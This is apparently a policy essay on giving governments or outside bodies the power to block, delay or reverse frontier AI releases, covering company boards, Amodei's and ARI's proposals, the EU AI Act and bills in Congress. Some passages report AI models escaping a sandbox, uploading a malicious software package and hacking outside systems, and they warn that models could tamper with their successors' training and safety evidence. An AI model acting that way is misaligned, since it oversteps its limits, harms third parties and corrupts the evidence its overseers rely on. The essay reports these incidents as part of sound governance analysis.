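A company can also avoid a review by deciding that a model doesn't need one. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, testified in a deposition in the same case that Sam Altman had wrongly told her the company's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip an internal safety board (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury*). If exemptions had required the reviewers' written approval, what Altman told her would not have mattered.

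It is unclear whether the joint board still operates. Both companies said in 2023 that its role might change. OpenAI's current safety framework gives its leadership the final decision. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026) describes the company's own review system, which covered nearly 2,500 generative AI products and features in the year to June 2026.

In October 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft announced that an independent panel of experts would verify any claim by OpenAI to have built artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can outperform people at most economically valuable work. Previously, OpenAI's board could decide this alone. Under the October 2025 terms, OpenAI would share revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI, and Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research would end at that point or in 2030, whichever came first.

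OpenAI could release a model while the panel was still deliberating, or after it had rejected OpenAI's claim to have reached AGI. The two companies can also renegotiate the terms without asking the experts. But the panel shows that when a business partner insists, a developer will let outsiders judge what its technology can do. OpenAI stood to gain from declaring AGI early and Microsoft stood to lose, so they needed a neutral party to decide. On a safety threshold, both companies would usually prefer the finding that lets the release go ahead, so neither has the same reason to ask for a panel. A law could require them to send threshold decisions to a similar one.

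OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee initially made recommendations. In September 2024, OpenAI made it an independent oversight committee of the board, chaired by Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University (OpenAI, *An update on our safety & security practices*, 2024). The following February, OpenAI (2025) confirmed that the committee could delay a major release until the company had resolved safety concerns.

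The committee gained firmer backing in October 2025, when OpenAI restructured its business and needed the attorneys general of California and Delaware not to object. In its commitments to them, OpenAI kept the committee within the non-profit foundation that controls the company, and confirmed that the committee could require safeguards or halt a release even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. On safety matters, the company's directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests. Kolter sits on the foundation's board but is only an observer on the company's board.

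This power is closer to a veto than to a sign-off, because the committee can stop a release on broad grounds, but the release goes ahead if the committee does nothing. The committee is still part of OpenAI, and most of the foundation's directors also serve on the company's board. The attorneys general are outside parties, but they don't approve models. They hold OpenAI to its undertakings, which makes the committee's power harder for the company to abolish than an ordinary company policy. It is not publicly known whether the committee has ever used this power. Kolter declined to tell the Associated Press in November 2025, citing confidentiality.

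The main power of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is to elect a majority of the company's board. Its trustees have no financial stake in the company. If the chief executive released a model that the trustees thought reckless, they could elect new directors, who could then dismiss the chief executive, but the model would already be in use. The threat of dismissal may make executives more careful, but they don't ordinarily have to wait for the Trust's approval before releasing a model.

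The Trust must approve a Risk Report only if the report relies heavily on the dangers of competitors' models, and the board can remove that requirement by amending the company's safety policy. The Trust's power to elect directors has a stronger legal basis in Anthropic's corporate documents. But when Anthropic introduced the Trust in 2023, it said that a large enough supermajority of shareholders could change the Trust's powers without the trustees' consent. This limited the trustees' independence from shareholders, who had the most to gain from a profitable release.

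## The case for a government power to block or reverse a release

Anthropic's trustees can replace directors but can't withdraw a model. A government with a binding veto could forbid a release or order the developer to reverse one. Supporters want to create that power by statute because a company can't rewrite a statute and its competitors have to obey it too.

### Amodei's essay

The most prominent supporter of this power is Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, one of the companies it would bind. His *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June 2026, compared frontier AI to cars, aircraft and drugs, which a modern economy needs but which can kill many people if badly designed. He proposed rules modelled on those of the Federal Aviation Administration. Frontier models would go through technical testing and auditing, and the government would block or reverse the release of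 any that fell short of high safety standards.

Two years earlier, Amodei thought it was too soon for such rules. Nobody knew what form the worst risks would take or how best to test for them, so a law might have created pointless work while missing the real dangers. Anthropic instead supported laws, such as SB 53, that made companies disclose their safety practices, so that lawmakers could learn what to target. Amodei now thinks the risks are clear enough to regulate. Anthropic's Mythos model has shown what frontier AI can do to computer security, and he believes biological risks may soon follow.

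He concedes that safety rules written in advance often focus on the wrong things. In Anthropic's experience with its own voluntary policy, a company following a fixed list of requirements can put 95% of its compliance effort into items that matter very little, while some of the biggest risks aren't on the list. A company can correct such a list much faster than Congress can.

Amodei would have qualified third parties test models for four risks:

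- offensive cyber capabilities;
- biological weapons;
- loss of control of AI systems;
- automated research and development that could accelerate the other three.

The testers could be a government agency or private organisations that the government authorises and inspects. If their assessment showed an unacceptable risk in one of these areas, the government could "block or deter" deployment. It couldn't use the power against a model that gave bad medical advice or displeased the president. Amodei also wants protections against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* said his ideas went far beyond anything Washington was seriously considering at the time.

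### Who would decide under Anthropic's framework

Alongside the essay, Anthropic (2026) published a framework for legislation. It covers developers of models that take more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations to train, a tenth of the threshold in the three state laws, if they also earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The spending test would cover a well-funded laboratory that doesn't yet sell much.

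These developers would publish a safety framework, a report on each significantly more capable or less protected model when they release it, and a wider risk report at least every six months. They would report critical safety incidents within 15 days. An independent evaluator would see the unredacted risk report and the most capable models, and would publish a review.

The framework is less definite about the veto. Anthropic recommends the reporting and testing duties outright, but it offers the power to block as a set of "possible approaches" that lawmakers could mix. In the main version, a government agency could act on any of four grounds:

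1. The developer hasn't completed or published a required report or evaluation.
2. The evaluator wasn't qualified or disinterested enough.
3. The evaluator didn't have enough time or access.
4. The developer's own assessment or the evaluator found that the models, as deployed, pose a significant risk of catastrophe in one of the four areas, even with their safeguards.

The agency could then seek fines, a ban on deploying further models until the developer fixed the violation, or, in extreme cases, limits on models already in use.

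One optional safeguard would stop the agency from acting on its own assessment of risk. If an evaluator with good access concluded that a model was safe and the agency's scientists disagreed, the agency could act only if it showed that the evaluator was unqualified, conflicted or short of time. This would prevent officials from inventing a danger to punish a company they disliked, but it would leave the most important technical judgement to an evaluator whom the developer might have chosen. Anthropic suggests that the government could rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random, particularly when the stakes are high.

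The timing also makes the power weaker than Amodei's comparison with aircraft implies. An aircraft needs a certificate before it can carry airline passengers. Under Anthropic's framework, a developer can release a model without waiting for the evaluator, who reviews the developer's latest risk report. That report could be months old, so the agency would often learn that a model is dangerous only after the public had it, when the agency could limit its use but not prevent its release.

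Another option would require the agency to go to court for any remedy. If a catastrophe were imminent, the agency could impose a temporary remedy itself, which would expire after a set period unless a court upheld it. Anthropic would also require the agency to treat equally capable models alike, so a developer could challenge an order by showing that officials had not acted against a rival's equally capable model.

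The framework sets no amounts for fines. According to Anthropic's summary, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, civil penalties would depend on global annual revenue and rise with repeated violations.

### Why Anthropic asks for a law

Anthropic could give an outside body a veto without waiting for Congress, for instance by signing a contract with METR or writing the power into its charter. It hasn't done so, and the outside reviewers under its safety policy can only comment. No other frontier developer appears to have granted a veto to a body independent of its business. OpenAI came closest with the Deployment Safety Board it shared with Microsoft. In September 2026, developers agreed to embedded evaluators and outside auditors, according to *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), but neither group can stop a release.

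Competition explains part of this reluctance. Suppose an outside body can veto only Anthropic's releases, and it blocks one. If a rival then sells a similar model to the same customers, Anthropic loses the sales and the public faces much the same danger. A law that blocked both models would protect the public without putting either company at a disadvantage to the other.

A developer could get around this problem with a conditional promise, such as a veto that takes effect once two named rivals accept the same terms. But agreements between competitors carry a legal risk. Lau and colleagues report that after Amodei called in September for the industry to slow down, four paying subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies had broken antitrust law by coordinating. A statute would avoid that risk. Still, neither problem prevents a company from granting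 a veto now over the most extreme cases, in which it would presumably want to hold the model back anyway.

### A version in which the government sets the standard

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) would give officials more control. Its paper *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* argues that the three leading developers have all retreated from or found ways around their safety promises in the past two years, and that no outside rule prevented this. ARI followed with a detailed plan in August 2026.

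That plan, ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, covers developers that have trained a model with at least 10<sup>26</sup> operations and spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. It would work as follows:

1. Each developer publishes a safety framework, which must include the conditions for stopping development or deployment.
2. A federal regulator sets minimum standards for these frameworks. Developers contribute their expertise but don't write the rules, and later standards can't expose the public to lower safety margins than earlier ones.
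3. Government examiners test the models and inspect the developer's practices. Accredited private firms may eventually share the work of checking compliance, but only the government judges whether a framework is adequate.
4. The government alone imposes binding consequences.

If a danger arises that the standards didn't anticipate, senior officials named in the statute could order a developer to stop work on a model, stop using it or recall it. The order would take effect at once but lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. If the government did ask, the order would stay in force during an expedited review, but would lapse if the court didn't rule by a fixed deadline. The court could uphold the order only if there was substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm.

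ARI also wants work to halt when a developer and the regulator disagree about whether a safeguard is adequate. Suppose the developer says a filter stops 99% of requests for help with a biological weapon, but an examiner measures 90%. The developer would have to wait until it and the regulator settled the dispute. The arrangement would then work like a sign-off requirement, and a slow regulator could hold up a safe model.

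ARI's list of risks is also wider. Besides weapons, cyberattacks, automated research and loss of control, it includes "harmful manipulation", such as foreign influence operations. A model could do real damage this way, but officials would find it easier to misuse a power over political persuasion than one over biological weapons. ARI's main protections are statutory criteria, judicial review and the expiry of the whole system after nine years unless Congress renews it.

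Other groups share ARI's central demand. In a letter to Senate leaders on 16 September, ARI (2026) and organisations including Consumer Reports, Common Sense Media and the Institute for Family Studies asked that the government, "not AI companies", set mandatory safety standards.

### The power that exists in the European Union

The EU can already take a frontier model off the market under its AI Act. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations poses "systemic risk". The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting that threshold or learning that it will. It must also test and secure the model, reduce its risks, and report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.

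A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, gives providers a way to show that they comply. Signatories send the AI Office their safety frameworks and a report on each model, normally by the time they put it on the market. METR's *Safety and Security Framework* (2025) is a sample of what a developer might write, drawn mainly from the code. The deadline for a first incident report depends on the harm, and runs from when the provider learns that its model was involved:

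| Type of incident | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of a model's weights | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights | 15 days |

The cybersecurity category could cover a case like OpenAI's hacks of outside systems, which SB 53 did not cover. Developers also have a commercial reason to cooperate. PPC Land's *Anthropic commits to EU AI Code of Practice compliance* linked Anthropic's decision to sign the code with its access to the European market.

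The Commission can intervene in stages. It can demand documents and, if those aren't enough, evaluate the model itself, including through access to the source code. A panel of independent scientists can prompt an evaluation by warning of a systemic risk. The AI Office may then open a "structured dialogue" with the provider, and the Commission can make any promises the provider makes in it binding. Under Article 93, the Commission may also ask the provider to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Although the article uses "request", a provider that refuses faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

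Article 93 gives little guidance on when a recall is justified. The Commission can demand new safeguards under the article only if it has a "serious and substantiated concern" about systemic risk. Read literally, the article doesn't apply that condition to a recall, which only has to be "necessary and appropriate". A provider could challenge a recall in the EU's courts, which would probably expect strong evidence for such a severe step.

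Providers' duties began on 2 August 2025, and the Commission's enforcement powers took effect a year later. Models already on the market when the duties began have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission doesn't appear to have used these powers to restrict, withdraw or recall a frontier model. The law doesn't require providers to wait for approval, so a release goes ahead unless the Commission intervenes. A recall in Europe also wouldn't remove the model from the American market.

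### The bills in Congress

Congress hasn't passed a law granting a comparable power. The table ranks the main proposals from least to most government control over a release. The details of Senator Mark Warner's bill come from PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026* (2026).

| Proposal | Status | What the developer must do | Can the government stop a release? | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
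| Great American AI Act (Obernolte and Trahan) | House discussion draft, 2026 | Publish safety reports and accept audits by licensed private firms | No clear power | $1 million per violation |
| Secure A.I. Development Act (Warner) | Introduced in the Senate | Give the National Security Agency the model's weights at least 21 days before release | No stated power, but fines for releasing without giving access | At least $100,000 a day |
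| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (Hawley and Blumenthal) | Introduced in the Senate, 2025 | Take part in a Department of Energy testing programme | Only if the developer doesn't take part | At least $1 million a day |
| FRONTIER Act (Obernolte and Trahan) | Introduced in the House, July 2026 | Publish reports; the largest developers also accept reviews of how well they control risk | Yes, if the risk is imminent | Up to $10 million a day for defying an order |

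In *Congress Should Do Something*, the lawyer Bullock (2026) argued that the main weakness of the Great American AI Act is what happens after an audit. CAISI could penalise a developer that failed to hire an auditor or hand over records, but perhaps not one that ignored the auditor's recommendations. Bullock still considered the draft the best federal framework proposed by then, mainly because CAISI could write detailed rules and would receive $100 million a year. He opposed passing it as written because it would override too many state laws.

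The Hawley-Blumenthal bill would bar developers from deploying a model unless they take part in the tests, but a developer would meet that condition even if its model did badly. The bill would also require the Department of Energy to report to Congress on what a permanent system should look like, so a veto based on test results might come later.

Obernolte and Trahan developed their draft into the FRONTIER Act, which is before the House Energy and Commerce Committee, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act*. They added an emergency power that the think tank FAI singled out as a "unique provision". The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a model that poses an "imminent catastrophic risk".

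Suppose the Secretary issues a provisional order on day 0. The order requires only a preliminary determination, and the Secretary can skip advance notice if the danger is too urgent to allow it. The developer has 10 days to request a hearing, and the Secretary must rule within 30 days of the request. If the developer asks on day 10 and the Secretary rules on day 40, the order lapses on day 45 unless the Secretary has issued a final order by then. A final order lasts up to 90 days, so the model could be off the market until day 135. The Secretary could then renew the order, but only with a new finding based on the facts at that time.

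Under the FRONTIER Act, no court could review a provisional order until the Secretary issued a final one, except on constitutional claims. A Secretary could therefore block a model for 45 days, let the order lapse and never have to defend it in court. Under ARI's plan, the government would have to go to court by day 3. The FRONTIER Act does bar a second provisional order on the same facts, and it requires the Secretary to show at the hearing that adequate evidence supports the order.

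"Imminent" is also broader than it sounds. The bill defines it as "present or impending", and a catastrophic risk only has to be "foreseeable and material", much as in SB 53. A Secretary could therefore argue that such a risk is "present" whenever a very capable model is on sale.

The bill would also bar federal officials, including the president, from restricting a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk except through this procedure. The administration used export controls for this purpose in June 2026, and the bill would rule that out, though officials could still impose them by giving a different reason. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) confirms that the bill would stop states from imposing new duties on frontier developers for transparency, audits and incident reporting. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* criticises how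 little the bill provides for the office that would run the system. The bill establishes the post of Under Secretary for AI Security in its list of definitions.

A rich company might choose to pay a small fine rather than obey. Suppose a developer with annual revenue of $50 billion breaks the rules for 90 days. Warner's minimum fine would be $9 million, less than two hours' revenue. The Hawley-Blumenthal minimum would be $90 million, or about 16 hours' revenue. One violation of a FRONTIER Act order could cost $900 million, and the EU's maximum fine would be $1.5 billion, or 11 days' revenue. Wilful violations of a FRONTIER Act order would also be crimes, which might worry executives more than the fine.

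Senators discussed going further in September. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a draft that would create a duty of care for AI companies, override state laws and let the government block unsafe models. The commerce secretary could have demanded proof that developers were taking reasonable precautions, according to *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026). *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that the negotiations had stalled by the end of the month.

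Senator John Kennedy, a Republican, asked for unanimous consent to advance his AI Emergency Button Act, a "kill switch" bill, but the Senate blocked it (The Express Tribune, *US Senate blocks AI 'kill switch' bill amid debate over superintelligence risks*, 2026). On 29 September, Warner made the same kind of request for the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act, and Senator Ted Cruz objected (Belmore, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*, 2026). A single objection defeats such a request, so neither failure shows how the full Senate would vote. Hawley and Blumenthal had pressed congressional leaders for a vote on their own bill two weeks earlier (Solender, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, 2026). But Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) found little consensus, and President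 Trump remained opposed to regulation.

Lau and colleagues report that Florida is seeking a court order to bar OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails. If the state succeeds, a judge could impose a restriction that Congress has never voted on.

### Capture, arbitrary use and delay

David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, has long accused Anthropic of using safety to shut out competitors. In October 2025 he said the company was pursuing a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". When Amodei called in November 2026 for a government power to block risky training, Sacks repeated the charge, as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026). Large companies do tend to bear regulation more easily. If complying cost $25 million a year, a developer with $500 million in revenue would spend 5% of it, while one with $50 billion would spend 0.05%.

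Most start-ups would fall below Anthropic's thresholds, but a challenger that has just grown past $500 million would have to compete with much larger companies under the same rules. ARI would have the government write the standards, which would make it harder for Anthropic or OpenAI to draft a test that suits its own models. A regulator that relies on their expertise could still end up copying their methods.

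The emergency power in the FRONTIER Act applies to developers of any size. This makes sense if the aim is to stop a catastrophe, since a small company's model can be as dangerous as a large one's. But a small company is less likely to survive 45 days without its main product.

Critics also worry that officials would use the power arbitrarily. In August 2026, Warner and four other Democratic senators complained that the administration treated new models unpredictably and judged them by opaque standards (Office of Sen. Warner's *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026)). Supporters of a statute see the same events as a reason to pass one. Bullock argues that officials had to improvise with laws designed for other purposes, and gave Anthropic no due process. A new law could require written reasons, equal treatment and a hearing.

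How much these protections would help depends on who makes the decision. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary must consult the Under Secretary for AI Security but doesn't need that official's agreement, and the Secretary answers to the president. A court could set aside a final order only if it was arbitrary, an abuse of discretion or otherwise unlawful, which gives the Secretary considerable latitude on technical questions. ARI's requirement of substantial evidence, which a court would test within days, is a better protection against a politically motivated order. But the government would have to assemble its evidence quickly, and might lose a case even if the model was dangerous.

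Amodei's essay illustrates the last danger, delay. He complains that a new drug typically takes seven or eight years to get through regulation, partly because regulators assume that most drugs won't work or won't be safe, and he wants faster approvals. An AI regulator could develop the same habits. Some in the industry already object to the lighter Great American AI Act, and Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* quotes a complaint about its "aggressive auditing regime". Amodei replies that AI is different, because he worries more that regulators will miss its risks than that they will slow it down.

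A veto should at least cause less delay than requiring approval for every model. Suppose developers release 100 models in a year. If each waited 10 days for approval, the total delay would be 1,000 days. If officials instead used a veto to hold back five for 45 days each, the total would be 225 days, and the other 95 would go out on time. The delay is shorter because officials don't examine every model before release, so the reduction is only worthwhile if they can spot the dangerous models soon enough to act.

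## Which decisions outside authority should reach

A government that can block releases still depends on decisions the developer made months earlier, when it wrote its thresholds, tested the model and began using it in-house. A veto can therefore constrain a developer a lot or hardly at all, depending on which of five decisions it covers.

| Decision | What a veto there could stop | What it would miss |
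|---|---|---|
| Setting or changing the safety framework | A weaker threshold or safeguard | A bad judgement under a good rule |
| Finding whether a model has crossed a threshold | A finding that a dangerous model is below the line | Dangers for which no threshold exists |
| Starting a large training run | The creation of the model | Abilities that nobody predicted |
| Using a model internally | Its use in AI research and other company work | Accidents during training and testing |
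| Releasing a model | Public use | Harm that begins inside the company |

### Changing the framework

When an outside body enforces a company's own safety framework, the company can change what is enforced by revising the framework. The February 2026 rewrite of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy shows how much one revision can change.

Under the previous version, one threshold was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic. If a model crossed it, the company had to write an "affirmative case" identifying the main risks from a model pursuing the wrong goals and explaining how Anthropic had reduced them. On 10 February, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 hadn't crossed the threshold. But it admitted that ruling this out was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It still published a report on the model's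 sabotage risks.

Two weeks later, version 3.0 removed that threshold. According to GovAI, Anthropic kept only the higher of its two thresholds for automated AI research, which a model meets if it could compress two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into one. Anthropic no longer commits to writing an affirmative case, though its Risk Reports may include some of the same material. It also dropped its implied promise to pause if it couldn't keep risks acceptable.

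The timing doesn't prove that Anthropic changed the threshold because a model was approaching it. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, says in his post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that he had been pushing for the change for about a year. Anthropic also kept its existing safeguards. GovAI's analysts reacted badly at first, but came to prefer an honest policy to promises the company wouldn't keep. Still, a regulator with the power to enforce the old threshold would have lost its grounds for acting as soon as the new version took effect.

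No outside party had to agree to the rewrite, though outsiders had some influence afterwards. Readers pointed out that the new threshold could mean either doubling researchers' productivity or doubling the overall rate of AI progress, and in April Anthropic clarified that it meant the second. The readers' input was advisory, and Anthropic said the clarification didn't significantly change the policy.

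A company can also leave a threshold alone and change what happens when a model crosses it. In May 2025, Anthropic amended a footnote so that one of its security standards no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders. An outside body with authority over frameworks would need to review changes to safeguards as well as to thresholds. It could allow minor edits and require sign-off only for changes that weaken a rule, though someone would have to decide which changes those were.

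### Finding that a model has crossed a threshold

A veto over dangerous releases is empty if the developer alone decides which models count as dangerous. Suppose a law lets a regulator block any model above a threshold, but the developer makes the threshold decision. Then

share of dangerous models stopped = share the developer declares × share of those the regulator blocks.

If the developer declares half of its dangerous models and the regulator blocks 90% of those, the veto stops 45% of the dangerous models. Better examiners could raise this to 50% at most, because they never rule on the other half. If the developer then rewrites the threshold so that only a fifth of its dangerous models meet it, the regulator can stop at most 20%, even though its legal power hasn't changed.

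Real thresholds are worded in ways that leave much room for judgement. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) uses the same high threshold for automated research as it does to define a "highly capable" model. Anthropic considers this threshold met "if we determine" that one of two conditions holds. One condition is that the pace of AI progress has doubled, or that Anthropic expects it to, plausibly because of automated research. A company that had also bought many more chips could attribute the acceleration to the chips instead, and an outsider would find that hard to disprove.

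Developers also have an incentive to find that a model falls below the line. Anthropic gave this as one of its reasons for the February rewrite, since declaring that a model had crossed a threshold could trigger very costly safeguards or even a pause.

Developers sometimes declare that a model has reached a safety threshold even when it is inconvenient. OpenAI placed Astra at its Critical level for cybersecurity two days before releasing it. Anthropic activated part of its policy around the time of its stock market debut in November, according to a Financial Times report summarised in Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026). These cases show that self-assessment can work, but the public can't tell how many times developers judged a borderline model to be below the threshold.

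An outside body could decide for itself whether a model crosses the threshold, or it could check every company finding that a model falls below it. Checking would require fewer resources, but the body would need access to models the company considers harmless. It would also need a settled definition of the threshold. In the commentary on OpenAI's blueprint for a federal law, Khan points out that the threshold definitions and the institutions to assess them don't yet exist, and that policymakers would have to do much of the work of creating them.

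### Starting a training run and using the result

Before a large training run, an official can check how many chips the developer plans to use and for how long, but can't test the model because it doesn't exist yet. A decision to block the run has to rest on a forecast based on earlier models, and that forecast may overestimate or underestimate the danger. Developers also train models in stages, so a model that looked harmless after the first stage could acquire a dangerous skill later. To catch this, outside authority would have to cover the later stages as well as the start of training.

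Authority over internal use applies to a finished model, which outsiders can test, and covers a period when the model can already do damage. Heath (2026) reported in August, in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, that OpenAI had paused frontier training after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment for testing it. Gangwar (2026) recounts in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the public library of Python software. A veto over release would not have prevented either incident. A veto over internal use might also have failed to prevent them if it applied only once testing was complete.

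A company's internal use of a model can also corrupt later decisions. Anthropic warns in its policy that models with extensive access inside AI companies could manipulate the training of their successors and the evidence about their own safety. If one did, an outside body that first saw the successor just before release would be relying on evidence that an earlier model had tampered with.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) describes a review process that the company already uses before internal deployment. A law could require an outside evaluator's agreement at that step, as well as at release.

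### Amodei's November proposals

Dario Amodei's June essay proposed a government power over releases. On 30 November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, extended this to earlier decisions. He set out five principles for legislation on companies at or near the frontier:

1. **Risk assessments.** A company would assess a new frontier model each time it started training it or using it internally, and would publicly disclose serious incidents.
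2. **Testing and auditing.** Government agencies or private organisations they license would test the models. The government could block a commercial release, a training run or an internal deployment that posed an unacceptable risk.
3. **Embedded evaluators.** Outside assessors with roughly employee-like access would check whether the company's safety practices were adequate and worked as described.
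4. **A speed limit on self-improvement.** A company would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a much more capable model to improve future frontier models. A government agency could lengthen the wait substantially.
5. **Pacing the frontier.** The government would block the training or deployment of models that reached set levels of capability without matching improvements in safety and security.

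Amodei also wants safeguards against arbitrary decisions, as he did in June. In *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027*, Parekh (2026) thinks the second and fifth principles together come close to a licence to train. An agency could stop a run because the model's safeguards hadn't kept up with its abilities, without showing that a catastrophe was imminent. The emergency power in the FRONTIER Act also covers development and internal use, but only when a risk is "imminent".

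Unlike the power to block, the waiting period would end by itself, even if nobody had found the model safe. If a company finished training a model on 1 March, a 60-day wait would end on 30 April. Until then, its researchers would have to use older models to develop the next generation. A slow agency couldn't hold up research indefinitely, but the wait would protect the public only if someone used the time to look for problems and could act on them.

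In September, Amodei had considered slowing development by limiting the computing power that companies devote to capabilities research. Parekh reports that Amodei now prefers capability thresholds because they reward companies for making their models safer. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026), who works at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, favors a cap on computing power instead. He supports giving the government the power to block training, but he expects disputed judgement calls because the science of risk assessment is immature. A cap would avoid some of those disputes, since officials would have to measure how much computing power a company used and for what, but not how dangerous the resulting model was.

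OpenAI published its own proposal on the same day. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman want AI companies to agree on limits to how far AI's abilities can exceed people's, with safeguards in place before each increase. Parekh notes that their essay specifies no government role, waiting period or enforcement. OpenAI's limits would apply before release, like Amodei's, but the companies would decide when to raise them.

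### Anthropic's voluntary delays

Amodei also announced voluntary steps by Anthropic. The company has delayed pretraining, the first and usually longest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to at least January. The delay is mainly to secure the model's weights and improve its alignment. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that no security incident prompted it. Anthropic has also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve.

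Anthropic is also trying a shorter version of the waiting period. For 14 days after training a model that "advances the frontier of capabilities", it won't use that model for research aimed at making future models more capable. Staff can still use it for safety and security work (Parekh, 2026, *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*). The company decides which models advance the frontier, so the wait has the same weakness as a release veto that depends on the developer deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold.

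Amodei calls the steps experiments, not permanent commitments. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) had already argued in September that Anthropic could revise Amodei's proposals whenever they got in its way. Karpf added that supervisors inside banks are effective because the government requires them to be there and can impose heavy fines. METR's staff at Anthropic may be able to see whether the company keeps to the 14 days, but they can't force it to.

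The AI Futures Project has estimated how much time these measures would gain. Lifland's figures are medians from a model of AI progress, with wide uncertainty. They assume that companies apply the wait to every improvement in their AI models, which he calls generous. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the same group's model to estimate the delay to superintelligence (AI far more capable than people).

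| Milestone | Delay from a 14-day wait | Delay from a 60-day wait, or 60 to 90 days in Lifland's estimates |
|---|---|---|
| AI fully automates AI research (Lifland) | About 2 weeks | About 2 months |
| AI can do nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) | About 4 weeks | About 3.5 to 5 months |
| Superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) | 37 days | 126 days |

The delay to superintelligence is longer than a single wait because the company has to wait again with each new model. Researchers limit the delay by continuing to work with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Both sets of estimates come from the same underlying model, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two independent forecasts would be. In September, Amodei hoped that pacing might give "an extra year or two". On these figures, a 60-day wait with each new model would delay superintelligence by about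 a third of a year.

The six-week training delay looks much smaller. Lifland estimates that it pushes back dangerous capabilities by a median of two or three days, though he thinks this is slightly too low. Other research continues while pretraining waits. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Both could be right, because a delay can make Anthropic lose much of its lead over competitors without slowing AI progress much. The estimate also leaves out the delay's main purpose. If Anthropic uses the six weeks to stop a thief from copying the model's weights, the public benefits even if the model is just as capable when it arrives.

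Some critics think a delay on this scale is inadequate. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) compared it to slowing a car from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to seek an agreement with China, since the American lead is too short to allow years of slowdown.

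### Whether authority should stop at release

The opposing view is that outside authority should begin when a model is released outside the company. OpenAI's blueprint partly reflects this, because it would require government evaluation only for public releases.

Earlier control would cover ordinary research. Amodei himself describes AI's role in building AI as a broad spectrum. Companies have for years used models to write code for filtering data and to make their chips' calculations more efficient. The rules for a waiting period have to distinguish this work from the kind that could get out of control. They also have to distinguish capabilities research from safety research, although one experiment can serve both. For example, a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably could make it both safer and more useful to customers. An official who had to approve such experiments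 would supervise scientists' daily work and might block research that would have made models safer.

Compliance is also harder to check. Anyone can see whether a company has put a model on sale, but from outside a data centre, a forbidden training run may look much like a permitted one. A company could also label a capabilities project as safety work. The strictest rules would then burden honest companies the most, because dishonest ones could evade them.

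Even supporters of slowing down accept that the means to do it are missing. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which warned that automated research could speed up AI development beyond people's ability to understand or control it. The number of signatories later reached 1,386. The statement said the world "lacks the technical and governance tools" to pace progress across the frontier, and asked the US government to support an international effort to build them. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, supported the aim but warned that a bad implementation could make things worse.

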